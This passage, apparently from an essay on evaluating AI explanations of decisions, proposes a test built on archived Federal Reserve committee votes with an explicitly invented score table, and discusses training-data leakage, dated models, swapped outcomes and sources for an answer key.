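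Others count a rationale as an explanation if it helps the person who receives it. Wang accepts this standard for communication, but a false reason can do harm even if it sounds helpful. If the bank tells the baker that her collateral was too low, she might offer her house as security and be refused again because of August.

People also rationalise, as the choice-blindness experiments with swapped photographs showed. Wang answers that psychologists therefore check verbal reports instead of simply believing them, and that models deserve the same treatment. This is fair, but awkward for historians, who cannot run experiments on the past. Wang says that purely observational work may often have to stop at hypotheses unless something independent separates the rival accounts. A strict reading would make most explanations of Kennedy's choice hypotheses too, but on a looser reading the agreement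 of tapes, letters and timing could be enough, since Wang lists changes over time and agreement between data sets as possible evidence.

Wang sets no general threshold because a measure that suits eye movements would be useless for archives. But without a threshold, a critic can keep inventing rival explanations, and a supporter can consider only those the model has already beaten.

Wang accepts anything that causally shaped a decision as a possible target, which is the most important gap for testing the remark attributed to Kissinger. A model could pass by correctly tracing the refusal to the loan officer's tiredness, without identifying his motivating reason. To test the remark, researchers have to name the motivating reason as their target.

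Wang's conclusion is also about evidence rather than ability. A model may already give correct explanations that nobody has tested properly, and Wang expects that some may eventually pass such tests in limited settings.

### A test on archived decisions

A test of whether AI systems can explain decisions could use the records of the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC). In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025), language models predicted whether the committee would raise, hold or lower its rate, using economic data and a report on regional conditions that were available before each meeting. A test of explanation would also have to check the reasons. The example below, including all its scores, is invented.

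The AI system must identify one member's motivating reason for one vote, because committee members can vote the same way for different reasons. Suppose a member opposes an interest rate cut although unemployment is rising. Members who do this usually fear inflation, but this one fears that a cut would weaken the dollar. The system gets only documents dated before the meeting, such as staff forecasts and the member's earlier letters and speeches. Before it learns the outcome, it must predict his vote, name his reason, and predict how he would have voted without that reason.

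The system's rival has two parts. A predictor reads the same papers and forecasts the vote. A narrator then receives the member's actual vote, writes a reason for it, and answers the question about how he would have voted without that reason. This makes the rival hard to beat, since the system never has the actual vote.

The examiners choose 100 votes, 50 in which the member had the usual reason and 50 in which he had an unusual one. They also find 50 votes that the same member faced again later, when one consideration had disappeared and little else had changed. As with the lifting of the bank's cap on loans, the later vote is evidence of how that consideration affected the earlier one. The member changed his vote in 25 of these cases and kept it in the other 25, so a system that always predicts a change would be right half the time. The examiners ask about the missing consideration whether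 or not the system named it as the reason.

The table shows invented scores for the rival and two possible results for the system.

| Percentage of votes | Rival | System, result A | System, result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote predicted correctly | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Reason plausible to experts | 92 | 92 | 84 |
| Correct reason when it was the usual one | 88 | 88 | 84 |
| Correct reason when it was unusual | 22 | 24 | 66 |
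| Correct vote without one consideration | 54 | 56 | 78 |

Result A would show that the system can predict votes and write plausible reasons, but the rival could do both too. Result B would suggest that the system is explaining decisions rather than telling plausible stories. It finds most of the unusual reasons and usually predicts correctly what would have happened without a particular consideration, which is close to one of the abilities on Hills's list. The experts find its reasons slightly less plausible, but this matters little because a true reason can be surprising.

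The examiners need many cases in which the obvious guess is wrong. If nine in ten votes had the usual reason, as might happen in an ordinary sample, the rival would name the correct reason in about 81 per cent of cases and the system with result B in about 82 per cent, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

### Histories in the training data

A system shown only old papers can still use what it learned in training. Its training text may include the committee's transcripts, the members' memoirs, and books about both. According to *HindsightBench* (2026), a model given economic data from September 2008 and told to reason as if it were that month can use information about the following months without disclosing it. In the archive test, a system could similarly reuse a historian's explanation of the vote and appear to have worked it out from the papers.

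Telling a model to ignore later events does not solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only what people knew before 2023. Some of the answers had become known before the models' training data ended, and others only afterwards. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done equally well on both groups of questions, but it removed only 48 per cent of the gap between them.

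The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also looked at questions from the last quarter of 2024, whose answers DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned in training but GPT-5.1 could not. DeepSeek's forecasts on these questions were much better than GPT-5.1's, although the two models were about equally accurate on questions whose answers neither could have learned. Reading the models' reasoning does not reveal such leaks. Models trained to reason at length hardly ever mentioned later events when told not to, but their remaining gap was larger than that of the other models.

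The examiners could ask each model for the member's reason without giving it any papers. If a model can answer from his name and the date alone, the test is not measuring what it gets from the evidence. But a score above chance does not prove that the model remembers the answer. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth had been above 2 per cent in that quarter. Models that could not have read about the outcome still scored up to 0.64 (guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1), because they had general expectations about dates and periods. Comparing a model with others whose training text always ended before the year in question therefore gives better evidence of memory than comparing it with guessing. Six of seven modern models did better than a group of such models.

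Researchers have begun to build models for this purpose. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents twelve models whose training text ends in successive years from 2013 to 2024. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a model trained on much older writing and warns that historical collections can contain later material. For example, a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 produced the words "Digitized by Google".

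The dated models are also small, with 1.3 billion parameters each. When Zhu and colleagues repeated their training on gambles with a model of two billion parameters, it predicted much less accurately than their larger model, and its reasoning did not compare average payoffs. If a dated model failed the archive test, its size might be the reason. Examiners could avoid this problem by using a private archive that no published history covers, or decisions that people have yet to make. Those people could write down their reasons as soon as they decided and keep them sealed until the system had answered.

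### Swapped outcomes

Another check is to give the AI system a false outcome. If a central bank committee member voted against an interest rate cut, the examiners say that he voted for it and ask why. A system that merely fits reasons to outcomes will cite unemployment as confidently as it would have cited inflation or the dollar to explain the actual vote.

People can be influenced in a similar way. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975) reported that telling people how a historical episode ended made that ending seem more likely to them and changed which facts they considered relevant, whether the ending was true or false. Most people were unaware of this effect. The finding may be less reliable than its fame suggests, since the FORRT replication database lists one successful replication and two failed ones in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*.

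The examiners could also give the system a false outcome after it has answered. It should then point out that the vote does not fit the papers, or at least become less certain of its account. But this would be weak evidence that it can explain the decision, because a good predictor can recognise an unlikely vote without knowing anyone's reason. A system that rejected every surprising outcome would also be wrong whenever a member really did something surprising. False outcomes are therefore useful mainly for exposing a system that accepts any outcome it is given.

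### What can serve as the answer key

The examiners need a source for the member's reason other than the system's answer. The committee's public statements are a poor source because they give the reasons that the members agreed to publish. A model could also match them just by learning what people usually say, as with the shoppers' reports about stockings.

The older transcripts of Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) meetings are better evidence of members' reasons. Staff had taped the meetings since the mid-1970s to help prepare the minutes, but until late 1993 members believed that the tapes had been recorded over, according to the London School of Economics article *Greater transparency at the Fed*. They then learned that transcripts existed, and the committee agreed to release past and future transcripts after five years. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon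 and Prat (2018) found large changes in how members communicated after this, with evidence that they became more disciplined but also conformed more.

The transcripts from before 1993 are therefore probably more candid than the later ones. But, like Kennedy with the military chiefs, a member may still have chosen the argument most likely to persuade his colleagues. Detailed private letters and notes written soon after the vote would help. Two historians could judge each reason independently, without seeing the system's answer.

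Later votes provide a check that does not depend on what the member said. If he claimed to oppose the cut because of the dollar, but still opposed it after the dollar had recovered and little else had changed, his claim becomes doubtful. However, he may have had a second reason that was enough on its own, and whether little else had changed is always a judgment. Later votes are also evidence of anything that caused his vote, whether or not he considered it a reason, so the statements and letters are needed to show that he treated the dollar as one.

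Experiments can provide clearer evidence of the reasons behind decisions, against which explanations can be checked. Researchers could ask loan officers to decide on invented applications, vary the season, the debts and the collateral separately, and have some officers think aloud. They would then have both the effect of each consideration and a report made at the time. The reasons are even clearer for artificial decision-makers with known rules, like the imaginary people who avoided complicated gambles, but explaining their decisions correctly is only a first step towards explaining human ones.

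Examiners using an archive should leave out votes for which the transcripts, letters and later votes point to different reasons. This makes the scores more trustworthy but removes many of the decisions that historians most want to explain, probably including Kennedy's choice of the blockade.
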